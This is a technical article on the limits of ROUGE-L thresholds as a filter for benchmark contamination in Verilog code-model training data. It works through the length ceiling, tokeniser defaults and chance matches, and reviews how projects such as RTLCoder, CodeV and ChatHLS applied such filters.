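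The formula also has a simple meaning in terms of edits. Turning one text into the other by deleting and inserting tokens takes at least $D=m+n-2L$ steps, so

$$F=1-\frac{D}{m+n}$$

Replacing a token takes one deletion and one insertion, so if someone copies a solution and replaces $k$ of its $n$ tokens with tokens found nowhere in the original, the score is $1-k/n$. Renaming alone lowers the score below 0.5 only if it changes more than half of the tokens, and names rarely make up that much of a Verilog module.

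### The length ceiling

Added text lowers the score much more easily. The LCS can't be longer than the shorter text, so ROUGE-L can't exceed $2\min(m,n)/(m+n)$, however much of the benchmark the training file contains. A benchmark solution of $n$ tokens copied whole into a file of $m$ tokens scores

$$F=\frac{2n}{m+n}$$

If a file of $m$ tokens contains an entire $n$-token solution, its ROUGE-L score is $2n/(m+n)$, which exceeds 0.5 only if $m<3n$. An 80-token solution in a 1,000-token file scores 160/1,080, or 0.15. To exceed a threshold $t$, the file has to be shorter than $(2/t-1)\,n$ tokens. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 extends this limit to only 5.7 times the length of the solution, and raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts the limit to 1.9 times.

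A penalty for extra length makes sense when grading summaries, because a summary three times as long as the reference is a worse summary. It makes much less sense when detecting contamination, because a model can still memorise a solution that appears in the middle of a long file.

This can happen with ordinary-sized files. Zhao and colleagues collected GitHub files with at least one complete module and deleted any file longer than 4,096 characters. If a token is about four characters including spacing, the longest remaining files have around 1,000 tokens, and an 80-token benchmark solution in one of them would easily pass the ROUGE-L filter. They also removed comments about licences and authors, which helps, but kept comments that explain the code.

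The score also depends on whether developers include the instruction with the code. Zhao and colleagues compared code with code, whereas Liu, Fang and colleagues scored each instruction together with its code. For example, a training sample might consist of a 60-token description followed by an exact copy of the 26-token multiplexer. Scored separately, the copied code would get 1.0 against the benchmark's code, but the whole sample gets only 52/112, or 0.46. If the benchmark item also includes a differently worded 60-token description, the copied code contributes only 52/172, or 0.30, and the rest of the score depends on how many words the descriptions share.

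The ceiling also applies to short training texts. The multiplexer's nine-token working line can score at most 18/35, or 0.51, against the full module, so a filter set at 0.5 would remove it only narrowly. Nine tokens copied from an 80-token solution would score 0.20.

### Why unrelated code scores well above zero

The AND gate's score of 0.85 is an extreme case of a general problem with ROUGE-L. The LCS allows gaps, so nearly any two texts share some tokens in the same order. Code produces more of these matches because it repeats a small set of tokens such as brackets, commas, `input` and `assign`.

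Results on random strings show how large this effect is. In 1975 Václav Chvátal and David Sankoff studied pairs of random strings of equal length, drawn from an alphabet of $k$ equally common symbols. As the strings get longer, the LCS divided by the length approaches a constant that depends only on $k$. For texts of equal length, ROUGE-L is this ratio, so the constant is also the average score of two long, unrelated random texts. Nobody knows an exact formula, but $2/(1+\sqrt{k})$ is a good approximation.

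| Equally common tokens | Approximate ROUGE-L of two long random texts |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |

Random texts with a vocabulary of nine tokens reach the usual threshold for removal. Real code has a larger vocabulary, but its tokens are not equally common. A rough adjustment uses the probability that two tokens drawn at random from the text match, which is $1/k$ for $k$ equally common tokens. The multiplexer has 17 different tokens, but two random draws match 7.1% of the time, as they would with 14 equally common tokens. Long random texts with that mix of tokens would score around 0.42.

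This estimate ignores shared word order, which raises real scores. Every Verilog module opens with `module` and a port list and closes with `endmodule`, and every assignment has its equals sign before its semicolon. Shorter random texts average somewhat less than the long-run constant, but their scores vary more from pair to pair.

Keeping the highest score over a whole benchmark adds to the problem. Suppose a clean training module's scores against VerilogEval's 156 solutions average 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would typically be about 0.48, close to the removal threshold even though nothing was copied. Real benchmark solutions resemble each other, so their scores are not independent and the increase would be smaller. The expected maximum still rises with the number of solutions, so the same threshold removes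 more clean code as developers add benchmarks to the filter.

Differences in length and prose, by contrast, lower the score. Liu, Fang and colleagues found that most of their training samples scored below 0.3 against the benchmarks. Those samples include English instructions, which have a larger vocabulary than Verilog, and many are probably much longer or shorter than the test case. A 400-token sample can't score above 0.33 against an 80-token one. A low score may therefore mean that the texts have little in common, or only that their lengths differ greatly. A fixed threshold will tend to wrongly remove short modules about as long as a benchmark solution and to miss copies in long files.

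### Scoring a short solution inside a long file

One remedy for the length ceiling is to divide by the length of the shorter text:

$$F_{\min}=\frac{L}{\min(m,n)}$$

A solution copied whole then scores 1.0 in a file of any length, and the calculation takes no longer than before. But unrelated long files also score close to 1.0. Suppose a file contains random tokens drawn from 14 equally common ones. A program that looks for the solution's first token, then the next occurrence of its second token and so on has to read 14 tokens on average for each match. In 1,000 tokens it would find about 70 of the solution's 80 tokens in order, so the file would score nearly 0.9. Ordinary ROUGE-L is no better at telling the two files apart, since it gives the file with the copy 0.15 and the random file about 0.13.

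Dividing by the shorter length also inflates the scores of very short training files. A file containing only `assign out =` scores 1.0 against any solution with those three tokens in that order. Developers who use this score would need to set a minimum length for both texts.

A better remedy is to slide a window as long as the benchmark solution over the file in fixed steps, compute ROUGE-L at each position and keep the highest score. If the window has $n$ tokens and the step is $s$, some window will start within $s/2$ tokens of the start of an exact copy, so the copy scores at least $1-s/(2n)$. For an 80-token solution and a step of 20, that is 0.875. Because both texts now have the same length, a length difference no longer limits the score. A random file with 14 equally common tokens would score a little over 0.4 in a typical window and somewhat more in its best one, still well below the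 copy's score.

Scoring by window takes more computing time than scoring the whole file at once. A 1,000-token file has 47 windows at this step, and each needs a table of 80 × 80 cells, for a total of about 300,000 cells. The single table for the whole file has 80,000. In general, using windows multiplies the computing time by about $n/s$, which is roughly four here. A step of one token would give every exact copy its full score of 1.0 but would take about 74 times as long as scoring the whole file.

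A window can also miss part of a copy. If someone spreads 40 tokens of comments evenly through an 80-token solution, the copy takes up 120 tokens, and an 80-token window holds only about 53 of the original ones. The score drops to 0.67. A somewhat wider window would include more of the copy but slightly lower the score of an unedited one.

Splitting files into modules is simpler than sliding a window, adds no table cells, and also helps MinHash. Splitting fails when someone pastes the solution's logic into a larger module, so a window is still useful for long modules.

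### What counts as a token

All of these scores assume a tokeniser that treats each keyword, name and symbol as one token. The most common software for computing ROUGE does not do this by default. Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation* describes rouge-score, a package that reproduces the results of Lin's original program. The developer notes *rouge-score* quote a comment in its source code that describes one step in normalising the text before scoring as "Replace any non-alpha-numeric characters with spaces." Lightning AI's package, which imitates rouge-score, has the same default.

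The package drops punctuation, which in Verilog includes nearly every operator. The expressions `a & b` and `a | b` both become `a b`, so an AND gate and an OR gate that use the same names get a perfect score of 1.0. The package also can't distinguish a signal `a` from its inverse `~a`, or `=` from `<=`, the two kinds of assignment that Verilog beginners often confuse. It removes underscores as well, which splits a name like `data_in` into two tokens.

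Removing punctuation, as the default tokeniser does, changes the result for the multiplexer. Each module then has 16 tokens. The renamed copy shares 13 of them with the original and scores 0.81, while the unrelated AND gate shares 14 and scores 0.88.

Dropping punctuation also raises the random baseline in this example. Two tokens drawn at random from the shortened multiplexer match 11.7% of the time instead of 7.1%. That is the match rate for a text with about nine equally common tokens, and it gives a random score of about 0.51. Although brackets and commas repeat often, `input` and the signal names do too, and they make up a larger share of the text once punctuation and operators are removed.

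Developers who call ROUGE through another library may not notice any of this. According to a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Which tokenizer does "rouge" metric uses under the hood?*, the company's ROUGE metric uses Google's code and default tokeniser, which was designed for English. *紅 (kurenai)*, an extension of rouge-score, shows that two identical Japanese texts score 0 because the tokeniser removes every character. It would also remove Chinese or Japanese comments from a Verilog file, which does little harm, but it would leave almost nothing of a program written with Russian keywords, as is usual on the 1C platform.

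rouge-score accepts a custom tokeniser, so developers can avoid the problem by passing it one that recognises Verilog symbols. Splitting on spaces is not enough. aac-metrics' *Source code for aac_metrics.functional.rouge_l* uses that method by default, and with it `assign out = sel ? b : a;` has eight tokens while `assign out=sel?b:a;` has two. The lines share only `assign`, so two versions of the same statement score 0.2 at $\beta=1$. This package also sets $\beta$ to 1.2 by default, which gives slightly more weight to how much of the reference text matches. The 80-token solution in a 1,000-token file would score 0.18 instead of 0.15.

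Single characters are a poor unit of comparison because code uses fewer than a hundred different ones, some of them very often, so unrelated files share long subsequences of letters and spaces.

Some packages don't compute the true LCS. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmeval.metrics.rouge* calls Python's standard text-comparison tool, which finds the longest unbroken match first and then looks for more matches on either side of it. For `p q r s x y z` and `x y z p 1 q 2 r 3 s`, the LCS is `p q r s`, with four tokens, but the tool matches `x y z` first and finds nothing to add, so it counts three. Copies with a block moved are the most likely to lose points this way.

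Google's package also offers two versions of ROUGE-L. rougeL ignores line breaks and is the score described above. rougeLsum treats each line as a sentence, compares every line of one text with every line of the other and combines the matches. The order of lines in code therefore mostly doesn't matter, and a copy with its lines rearranged would still score 1.0. However, unrelated files would also have more ways to match.

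Neither Liu, Fang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues name the tokeniser when they describe their filters. A threshold of 0.5 could therefore mean something different in each project, and another team can't reproduce either filter from the formula alone.

### One module after several edits

A half adder is a circuit that adds two bits, and its code is long enough to show how different edits affect the score.

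```verilog
module half_add(input a, input b, output sum, output carry);
  assign sum = a ^ b;
  assign carry = a & b;
endmodule
```

With punctuation included, it has 31 tokens and 27 different 5-grams. The table compares it with six other snippets, each either an edited version or unrelated code, using 5-gram coverage and ROUGE-L with $\beta=1$.

| Training file | LCS | Tokens in file | ROUGE-L | 5-gram coverage |
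|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 31 | 31 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Module and outputs renamed | 26 | 31 | 0.84 | 30% |
| Every name replaced | 20 | 31 | 0.65 | 0% |
| Two assignments swapped | 27 | 31 | 0.87 | 78% |
| Two six-token comments added | 31 | 43 | 0.84 | 70% |
| Module and outputs renamed, assignments swapped, comments added | 24 | 43 | 0.65 | 22% |
| Half subtractor | 26 | 32 | 0.83 | 26% |

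The measures differ most on renamed code. Replacing all five names changes 11 tokens and leaves no run of five tokens unchanged, so the 5-gram search finds no match. ROUGE-L is still 0.65 because the keywords and symbols remain in order.

Swapping the two assignments shortens the LCS by only four tokens. The lines have the same structure, so the LCS matches each line with the one now in its position and loses only the output names and the operators. Matching just one of the seven-token assignments with its moved copy instead would lose seven tokens. Swapping longer, less similar blocks would lower the score more. Exchanging the two halves of a file would lower it to 0.5 if the halves had no tokens in common.

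Comments don't reduce the LCS, but they make the file longer. A copy of this module would need 62 tokens of comments, twice the length of the code, to bring its score down to 0.5. Deleting comments before scoring restores both measures to their maximum.

The half subtractor, which computes `diff = a ^ b` and `borrow = ~a & b`, is an independent design that someone might write for a different exercise. It scores 0.83, almost the same as the copy with three new names and well above the copy with every name replaced, so no ROUGE-L threshold can remove that last copy and keep the subtractor. For modules this small, ROUGE-L flags edited copies well but doesn't reliably distinguish them from similar circuits, so a person or a more precise check has to decide.

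### The cost of comparing every pair

The LCS table has one cell for every pair of tokens, so comparing two texts takes $m\times n$ steps. Memory is less of a concern because the program needs only the previous row to fill in the next one. The total amount of computation depends mainly on whether developers compare the training data with a benchmark or with itself.

Zhao and colleagues kept about 165,000 Verilog modules. The table below estimates how long it would take to compare that many files, and 100 million files, with 185 benchmark solutions (156 from VerilogEval and 29 from the version of RTLLM they used). It assumes 300 tokens per training file, 100 per solution and a single processor core. A compiled program might fill about a billion cells per second, and rouge-score, which is written entirely in Python, might fill about 10 million.

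| Comparison | Pairs | Compiled program | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165,000 files with the benchmarks | 31 million | 15 minutes | 25 hours |
| 100 million files with the benchmarks | 18.5 billion | 6 days | 1.8 years |
| 165,000 files with each other | 14 billion | 14 days | 4 years |
| 100 million files with each other | 5 quadrillion | 14,000 years | 1.4 million years |

These rough estimates show that a Verilog fine-tuning set needs no shortcut. Even a slow program can compare every module with both benchmarks in about a day, and the work is easy to split among many cores. For 100 million files, a compiled program running on 64 cores would take about two and a half hours. Using sliding windows that advance by a quarter of the solution's length would raise that to about ten hours.

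Some shortcuts save time without missing any pair that full ROUGE-L would flag. At a threshold of 0.5, the program can skip a pair if one text is at least three times as long as the other. It can also count the tokens the two texts share, ignoring order. The LCS can't be larger than this count, so the program can skip the pair if twice the count divided by $m+n$ is at most 0.5. This check rules out few pairs of short Verilog modules, because they use the same tokens, but it works better on files with varied names. Compiled programs can also process 64 cells of the table at once by storing them as the bits of a single number.

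Developers need a faster first pass, such as an n-gram index or MinHash-LSH, when they compare a large corpus with itself or check it against many benchmarks with thousands of items. The filter can then find only copies that the first pass selects. The half adder with every name replaced scores 0.65 on ROUGE-L, but it shares no 5-gram with the original, so a first pass based on 5-grams would miss it. Replacing every name with a placeholder before the first pass would catch that copy, but it would also leave many more candidates to score.

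## How code models have applied ROUGE-L thresholds

The 0.5 threshold in Verilog work comes from RTLCoder, first posted in 2023. Later projects reused the threshold on different kinds of text, and none has reported comparing it with another value.

### RTLCoder's filter

Liu, Fang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write their training data. The model listed about 350 hardware keywords, such as types of multiplier, and expanded them into roughly 5,000 instructions. It wrote more instructions from Verilog files that an earlier project had collected, then varied and combined the instructions until the pool had over 50,000. GPT-3.5 also wrote at least five answers to each instruction. A syntax checker rejected invalid code, which left just over 27,000 instruction-answer pairs.

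Benchmark problems could have entered the training set through the collected files or through text GPT-3.5 had memorized. Before training, the team therefore joined each instruction to its code and computed ROUGE-L against every test case in VerilogEval and RTLLM. Most samples scored below 0.3. The team removed about 100 samples that scored above 0.5, or 0.4% of the set.

They give a reason for using ROUGE-L but not for their choice of threshold. They write that ROUGE-L is widely used for language models, "such as by OpenAI", and cite the GPT-4 technical report. That report is weak support because OpenAI's contamination check for GPT-4 didn't use ROUGE-L. OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, took three random 50-character pieces of each test item and looked for exact matches in the training data.

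The 0.5 threshold is somewhat defensible because only 100 samples scored above it. Even if all 100 were false removals, the model would have lost little. A version trained on 10,000 random samples, some 17,000 fewer than the final model, reached 36.7% pass@1 on VerilogEval's human-written prompts, compared with 41.6% for the final model. Losing those 17,000 samples therefore lowered pass@1 by about five percentage points at most.

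The filter's benefit is harder to judge. Liu, Fang and colleagues don't report reading the 100 samples, which would have given an estimate of precision, or training a model with them left in. They also don't say whether "test case" here means the description, the reference code or both.

If the comparison included both, differently worded descriptions could still hide a copied solution. Suppose a training sample and a benchmark item have the same length, and code makes up a share $c$ of each. The code is an exact copy, while the descriptions have only a fraction $q$ of their tokens in common, in the same order. The sample then scores about

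$$F=c+(1-c)\,q$$

If $q$ is 0.2, the score exceeds 0.5 only when code makes up more than 37.5% of the sample. Many VerilogEval solutions are short, and Liu, Fang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for detailed instructions, so code probably makes up less than 37.5% of some samples. Scoring the instructions and the code separately would catch these copies, as well as copied problems with new solutions.

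### CodeV's code-only comparison

Zhao and colleagues adopted the threshold in 2024 for CodeV, which they trained on Verilog modules collected from GitHub. They used GPT-3.5 only to describe the modules, because they had found that it described Verilog correctly 64.7% of the time but wrote it correctly only 33.5% of the time.

They started with over 1.5 million Verilog modules and removed long files, files that depended on other files, and licence comments. A MinHash pass then compared each file with the ones before it and dropped it if the estimated Jaccard similarity exceeded 0.8. Each signature had 128 values, so an estimate near 0.8 is typically off by about 0.035. Finally, a compiler rejected files with syntax errors. After these steps and the benchmark filter, about 165,000 modules remained, or 11% of the original set. The same process reduced 24,000 modules in Chisel, a newer hardware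 language, to 18,700.

The MinHash step removes few edited copies of a short benchmark solution. If fifty students upload the same HDLBits exercise with different signal names, many versions can survive deduplication, and the ROUGE-L filter has to remove each one.

Zhao and colleagues write that they followed RTLCoder in setting $\beta=1$ and removing every sample that scored above 0.5. But they compared code with code, and unrelated Verilog modules tend to score higher than samples that include English instructions. The same threshold should therefore remove a larger share of clean data from CodeV than the 0.4% it removed from RTLCoder.

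Zhao and colleagues plot a histogram of the scores and mark the cut at 0.5, but their description of the filter doesn't include the number of modules removed. Removing 50,000 modules rather than 500 would matter, because CodeV benefited from more data. The same base model scored 52.7% pass@1 on VerilogEval's human-written prompts when trained on 165,000 modules, and 39.1% when trained on 27,000. Their planned experiments vary the training data, the training method and the sampling temperature, but not the ROUGE-L threshold.

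The filter also doesn't check the descriptions. GPT-3.5 wrote them from a prompt that contained five worked examples, named `ringer`, `dff16e`, `count1to10`, `lfsr5` and `gatesv100`. All five are exercises on HDLBits, the site that supplied VerilogEval's problems. CodeV trains on the descriptions GPT-3.5 wrote in imitation of those examples, not on the prompt. This is a milder problem than a copied solution, but comparing code with code can't detect it.

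### Verilog models since 2025

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept the 0.5 rule in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*. Several of them had also worked on CodeV, so this is not an independent endorsement. They again started with Verilog from GitHub and used DeepSeek-V3 to describe it. DeepSeek-R1 then generated reasoning and a new version of the code from each description, which gave about 150,000 samples.

Three filters reduced the set to 87,000 samples. The first removed problems that two existing Qwen2.5-Coder models could already solve, and the second required that the original code could be turned into a circuit. The third removed samples whose new code had a ROUGE-L above 0.5 with either version of VerilogEval or with versions 1.1 and 2 of RTLLM. Zhu and colleagues report only the combined result, so it is unclear how many of the 63,000 removed samples failed the benchmark filter. The filters may also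 overlap, because the first would already have removed any benchmark problem whose solution Qwen2.5-Coder had memorised.

Scoring the new code makes sense for the first stage of training, in which the model learns to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's output. But the model also learns to reproduce the reasoning, which the filter doesn't check for draft solutions.

The second stage leaves a larger gap. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and earns a reward if its circuit behaves like the original code from GitHub. Suppose that original is a copy of a VerilogEval solution, but DeepSeek-R1's rewrite of it scores only 0.45 and passes the filter. The model can then practise a benchmark problem and be rewarded for matching the behaviour of the benchmark's own solution. Only about 3,100 problems reached this stage, so comparing their descriptions and original code with the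 benchmarks would have taken little time.

Other recent projects describe cleaning steps that would not remove benchmark problems. *VERIRL* (2025) selected 53,000 problems from the roughly 700,000 in PyraNet by removing near-duplicates, compiling the code and applying quality scores. *RTLSeek* (2026) gathered data from GitHub and Hugging Face, kept 5,167 pairs whose code passed a commercial synthesis tool, and tested its model on all of RTLLM. Quality screening may raise the share of benchmark solutions in the data, because reference solutions compile and are usually well written.

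Some projects start from RTLCoder's data and may assume that it is clean. *VeriReason* (2025) uses 26,500 RTLCoder samples and tests on VerilogEval. It checks the syntax and has a GPT model judge whether the code matches the instruction, but neither check compares the samples with the benchmark. Liu, Fang and colleagues describe removing the 100 similar samples for their own training run and, separately, publishing their complete generated dataset. The published dataset may therefore still contain those samples, so anyone who downloads it would be wise to run the filter again.

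*VeriThoughts* (2025) draws on MetRex, a collection of 25,800 designs that includes RTLCoder's, and uses one model to write new prompts and another to write new code. ROUGE-L scores computed for the old instructions and code don't apply to the new text, so a team that rewrites its data has to repeat the comparison, even if the circuits are the same.

*VeriContaminated* (2025) simulated contamination by fine-tuning a Llama model on RTLCoder's dataset, which other groups use as ordinary training data, and then tested the model on VerilogEval and RTLLM.

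*Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026), which trains a reranker (a model that picks the best of several candidate programs), measured overlap between problems instead. It compared each benchmark problem's prompt and module header with the most similar question in the training data. The median word overlap was 0.285 for VerilogEval and 0.437 for ResBench, a set of 56 hardware problems, and the highest overlaps were 0.667 and 0.764. These numbers can't be compared with the 0.5 threshold because other teams applied it to code or to joined text.

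The paper treats the remaining overlap as harmless because its training records contain a requirement, a candidate program and a yes-or-no verdict, but no reference answer. This is only partly convincing, because a candidate with a "yes" verdict is in effect an answer, and a reranker trained on one for a benchmark problem has an advantage on that problem.

The paper also argues that benchmark problems are less similar to the training data than training items are to each other, as measured by a model that compares meaning. This baseline is more informative than a similarity score alone, but it is easy to pass if the training set contains many near-duplicates, because even a lightly edited benchmark problem could then look comparatively distant.

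### ChatHLS and the joined training set

In *ChatHLS*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) also compared test similarity with a baseline from inside the training data, but used ROUGE-L. Their models work on high-level synthesis, which converts code written in a restricted form of C into a circuit. One model, trained on 10,878 samples, diagnoses bugs, and another, trained on 4,804, chooses optimisation settings.

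For each model, the team joined the whole training set into one text $S$ and scored every test task $T$ against it:

$$F=\frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(S,T)}{|S|+|T|}$$

All scores were well below 0.15. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the training and test data differ significantly, which they consider important for reducing the risk of leakage. The table below compares their method with the three Verilog filters.

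| Work | Texts compared | Score | Threshold | Samples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Fang and colleagues | Instruction and code joined, against each test case | ROUGE-L | 0.5 | About 100 of 27,000 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Training module against each benchmark solution | ROUGE-L with β = 1, highest value kept | 0.5 | No count given |
| Zhu and colleagues | Code by DeepSeek-R1, against four benchmark versions | ROUGE-L | 0.5 | No separate count |
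| Li and colleagues | Whole training set joined, against each test task | ROUGE-L with β = 1 | None, but all scores under 0.15 | Analysis only |

The ChatHLS score could not have revealed a copy. The LCS can't be longer than the test task, and the training set is thousands of times longer than a typical task. If the training set has $N$ samples and the task is as long as an average one, the highest possible score is

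$$F_{\max}=\frac{2}{N+1}$$

A task that appears word for word in the training data can score at most 0.00018 for the debugging model and 0.00042 for the optimisation model. To reach the 0.15 threshold, a task would have to be about 8% as long as the training set, which for the debugging model means as long as 880 average samples. The scores would therefore have stayed under 0.15 even if every test task had been in the training data.

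A lower threshold wouldn't help. In a text of that size, the tokens of almost any short program occur somewhere in the right order, so a new task would score nearly as high as a copied one of the same length. The score would depend almost entirely on the length of the task.

If some scores were close to 0.1, the team must have computed something other than the formula, perhaps an average over pairs. An average would also hide a copy, because one sample scoring 1.0 among 10,877 others scoring 0.1 raises the mean by less than 0.0001. To find a copy, the team would need each test task's highest score over individual training samples, as in the Verilog filters.

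A working check would be useful here because the training and test data come from related sources. The team made the 10,878 debugging samples by inserting bugs into 35 correct designs from two public collections, about 310 samples per design. The 591 test cases come from the same two collections and from 15 designs made by hand. Li and colleagues argue that their procedure makes the specific buggy samples unique and unseen. The bugs may be new while the correct program underneath is familiar, and a model that has memorized the correct program can more easily detect what changed.

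None of this shows that the model's 93.4% pass@1 on debugging is inflated. If the team kept each design entirely within either the training set or the test set, the problem is much smaller, as it was when Allamanis kept whole projects together.

### Self-Instruct's 0.7 and the Qwen rule

Developers sometimes use a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.7, which *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) made popular for a different purpose. Self-Instruct has a language model write its own training tasks. It starts with 175 tasks written by people and adds a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L with every existing instruction is below 0.7. RTLCoder's data generation similarly discarded new instructions that were too close to the existing pool, though Liu, Fang and colleagues don't give the threshold.

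Both checks are meant to keep the data varied, so a missed near-repeat only adds one redundant task to the training set, whereas a missed benchmark problem can raise the model's score. Self-Instruct also compares short English instructions, which overlap by chance less than code does. Its 0.7 threshold is therefore not evidence for using 0.7, or any other value, to decontaminate Verilog.

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of models from Alibaba, uses the LCS for decontamination but divides it by the length of the shorter text. The team removes a training text $s$ if some test text $t$ satisfies both

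$$\mathrm{LCS}(s,t)\ge 13 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{LCS}(s,t)\ge 0.6\,\min(|s|,|t|)$$

For two texts of equal length, the second condition is equivalent to a ROUGE-L of at least 0.6. The first condition keeps very short texts from being flagged. It resembles the 13-gram rule but is much easier to meet, because the 13 tokens don't have to be adjacent.

The table applies the three thresholds to examples from the previous section, counting each keyword, name and symbol as a token. The random file has 1,000 tokens, each drawn with equal probability from a set of 14.

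| Training text and benchmark solution | ROUGE-L | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Qwen rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half adder with every name replaced | 0.65 | Remove | Keep | Remove |
| Half subtractor against half adder | 0.83 | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Multiplexer's working line against the full module | 0.51 | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| 80-token solution copied into a 1,000-token file | 0.15 | Keep | Keep | Remove |
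| Random file against an 80-token solution | 0.13 | Keep | Keep | Remove |

Only the Qwen rule detects the solution in the long file, because the length ceiling doesn't apply to that rule. But it also removes the random file, which contains about 70 of the solution's 80 tokens in the right order, when the rule requires only 48. If applied to whole Verilog files, the rule could remove most of the long ones, though it is less likely to remove English documents.

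The Qwen team presents the rule as part of n-gram matching, so a pair may also need to share an exact run of tokens before the LCS matters. That requirement would protect the random file from removal, but it would protect real Verilog less, because a long file can easily share a port list or a standard clock-and-reset line with a benchmark solution.

The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler rule for the same company's code models. The team removed any training text that shared ten consecutive words with test data from benchmarks such as HumanEval, MBPP and two sets of maths problems. None of the benchmarks the report names tests Verilog. Zhu and colleagues built CodeV-R1 on one of these models, and they applied their 0.5 filter only to the data they added, not to the base model's training data.

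## Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold removes more leaked benchmark solutions from the training data, but it also removes more legitimate code. To judge whether the usual 0.5 is a good compromise, developers would have to read a sample of matches, identify which are real leaks, and decide how much a missed leak matters compared with a lost training file.

### Weighing leaks against lost data

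Suppose a missed leak does as much harm as $k$ false removals, and a share $p$ of the training items at some score are contaminated. Keeping those items costs $kp$ per item on average, and removing them costs $1-p$. Removal is the better choice when

$$p>\frac{1}{1+k}$$

If one leak does as much harm as 99 false removals, developers should remove any group of items in which more than 1% are contaminated, even when almost all of the group is clean.

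Most removals often are mistakes, because leaks are rare. Imagine a training set of 165,000 Verilog modules, about the size of CodeV's, with 200 leaked benchmark solutions in it. A filter removes 90% of the leaks and only 0.5% of the clean modules. That sounds accurate, but it deletes 180 leaks and 824 clean modules, so only about 18% of its removals are correct. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the items are leaks, the filter's recall is $R$ and it removes a share $f$ of the clean items (its false-positive rate), then

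$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)f}$$

The same filter would have a precision of 69% if there were 2,000 leaks instead of 200, and 2% if there were 20. To reach 90% precision with 200 leaks, it could remove at most about one in every 8,200 clean modules.

A precision of 18% may still be acceptable, since the filter removes only 0.5% of the clean data. When Zhao and colleagues enlarged CodeV's training set, each thousand extra modules added about 0.1 points on VerilogEval's human-written prompts. At that rate, losing 824 clean modules would lower the score by less than 0.1 points. Memorising one VerilogEval problem that the model would otherwise get wrong would raise it by 0.64 points, about as much as adding 6,500 clean modules.

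That figure is probably too high. Many leaks don't change the result, because the model would have solved the problem anyway or doesn't memorise the solution. The code that a VerilogEval filter removes by mistake is also mostly small counters, adders and multiplexers, so the model loses practice on the kinds of circuits the benchmark tests. But even if only one leak in 65 changed a result, $k$ would be about 100.

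### A labelled test of eight removal rules

In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) measured how often removals are correct. Xin checked 1.67 million training items from sixteen open collections of maths problems for reinforcement learning against 1,949 problems from six maths benchmarks. The study tested eight rules for deciding what to remove.

The exact rule removes a training problem only if it matches a benchmark problem almost character for character. The lexical rule also removes problems with a 13-gram coverage of at least 0.5 or an estimated Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7. Five more rules also compare meaning, using an embedding model that turns each problem into a vector. They remove a problem if the cosine similarity between its vector and a benchmark problem's vector reaches a threshold between 0.80 and 0.98. The last rule relies mainly on a language model that judges doubtful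 pairs one at a time.

The three searches produced 21,796 candidate pairs, each with a training problem and a benchmark problem. Two reviewers labelled 594 of them without seeing the scores, the rules' decisions or each other's labels. They agreed on 89.4%, and a further review settled the rest. A pair counted as contaminated if the two problems were the same, even if worded differently, or if the training item revealed the benchmark solution. Pairs that shared a template but used different numbers did not count.

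Xin used 448 pairs for calibration and held out 146 from three collections and a set of benchmark questions that were absent from the calibration pairs. Before anyone read a label, Xin also decided to choose the lowest cosine threshold with at least 90% precision on the calibration pairs, counting uncertain pairs as errors. None of the five values met this requirement, and the highest precision was 21%, at a threshold of 0.90.

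The table gives the main results. Precision excludes uncertain pairs. The last column comes from a separate sample of 80 training problems. The reviewers read every candidate match for these problems, because a problem can differ from one benchmark question and still be a copy of another.

| Rule | Precision, calibration | Precision, held-out | Recall, held-out | Items removed from all 1.67 million | False removals in the 80-item sample |
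|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 100% | 7% | 82 | None removed |
| Lexical | 18% | 70% | 30% | 1,021 | 1 of 4 |
| Lexical or cosine ≥ 0.98 | 21% | 70% | 30% | 1,106 | 1 of 4 |
| Lexical or cosine ≥ 0.95 | 21% | 82% | 63% | 1,491 | 1 of 5 |
| Lexical or cosine ≥ 0.90 | 22% | 67% | 88% | 2,720 | 3 of 7 |
| Lexical or cosine ≥ 0.85 | 11% | 28% | 97% | 7,701 | 19 of 25 |
| Lexical or cosine ≥ 0.80 | 5% | 16% | 99% | 16,067 | 52 of 59 |
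| Judge | 95% | 98% | 98% | 1,314 | 0 of 6 |

At a cosine threshold of 0.80, 52 of the 59 sampled removals were false. The judge found nearly as many real matches while removing a twelfth as many items. It scored 81% on the calibration pairs when uncertain pairs count as errors, below the 90% target, but reached 94% on the held-out pairs. None of its six removals was found to be false, but this is weak evidence of a low error rate. One removal remained unresolved, and even six correct removals out of six would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 40%.

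The lexical rule had a precision of 18% on one part of the data and 70% on the other, with the same thresholds. A developer therefore can't expect a threshold from another study to give the same precision.

Every rule removed little data. Even the 0.80 threshold removed less than 1% of the items and hardly changed each collection's share of the total. Xin trained no models, so the study can't show whether losing those problems would do harm. But the 0.80 threshold removed 14,753 more items than the judge did, and its recall was less than one percentage point higher, which is a poor trade-off at almost any value of $k$.

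It is uncertain how far these results apply to Verilog. The data is English-language maths, in which writers often reuse a problem with new numbers. Verilog presents a similar difficulty, since a four-bit and an eight-bit counter differ in about as much text as two versions of a maths problem. The scores are cosine similarities, so a score of 0.80 has no counterpart on the ROUGE-L scale. The recall figures also cover only the candidate pairs, so they leave out any leak so well disguised that none of the searches returned it.

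### Why precision can fall as the threshold rises

On the held-out pairs, raising the cosine threshold from 0.95 to 0.98 lowered precision from 82% to 70%. This can happen because the rule removes an item if it passes either the lexical test or the cosine test, so a higher cosine threshold doesn't remove any of the lexical test's mistakes.

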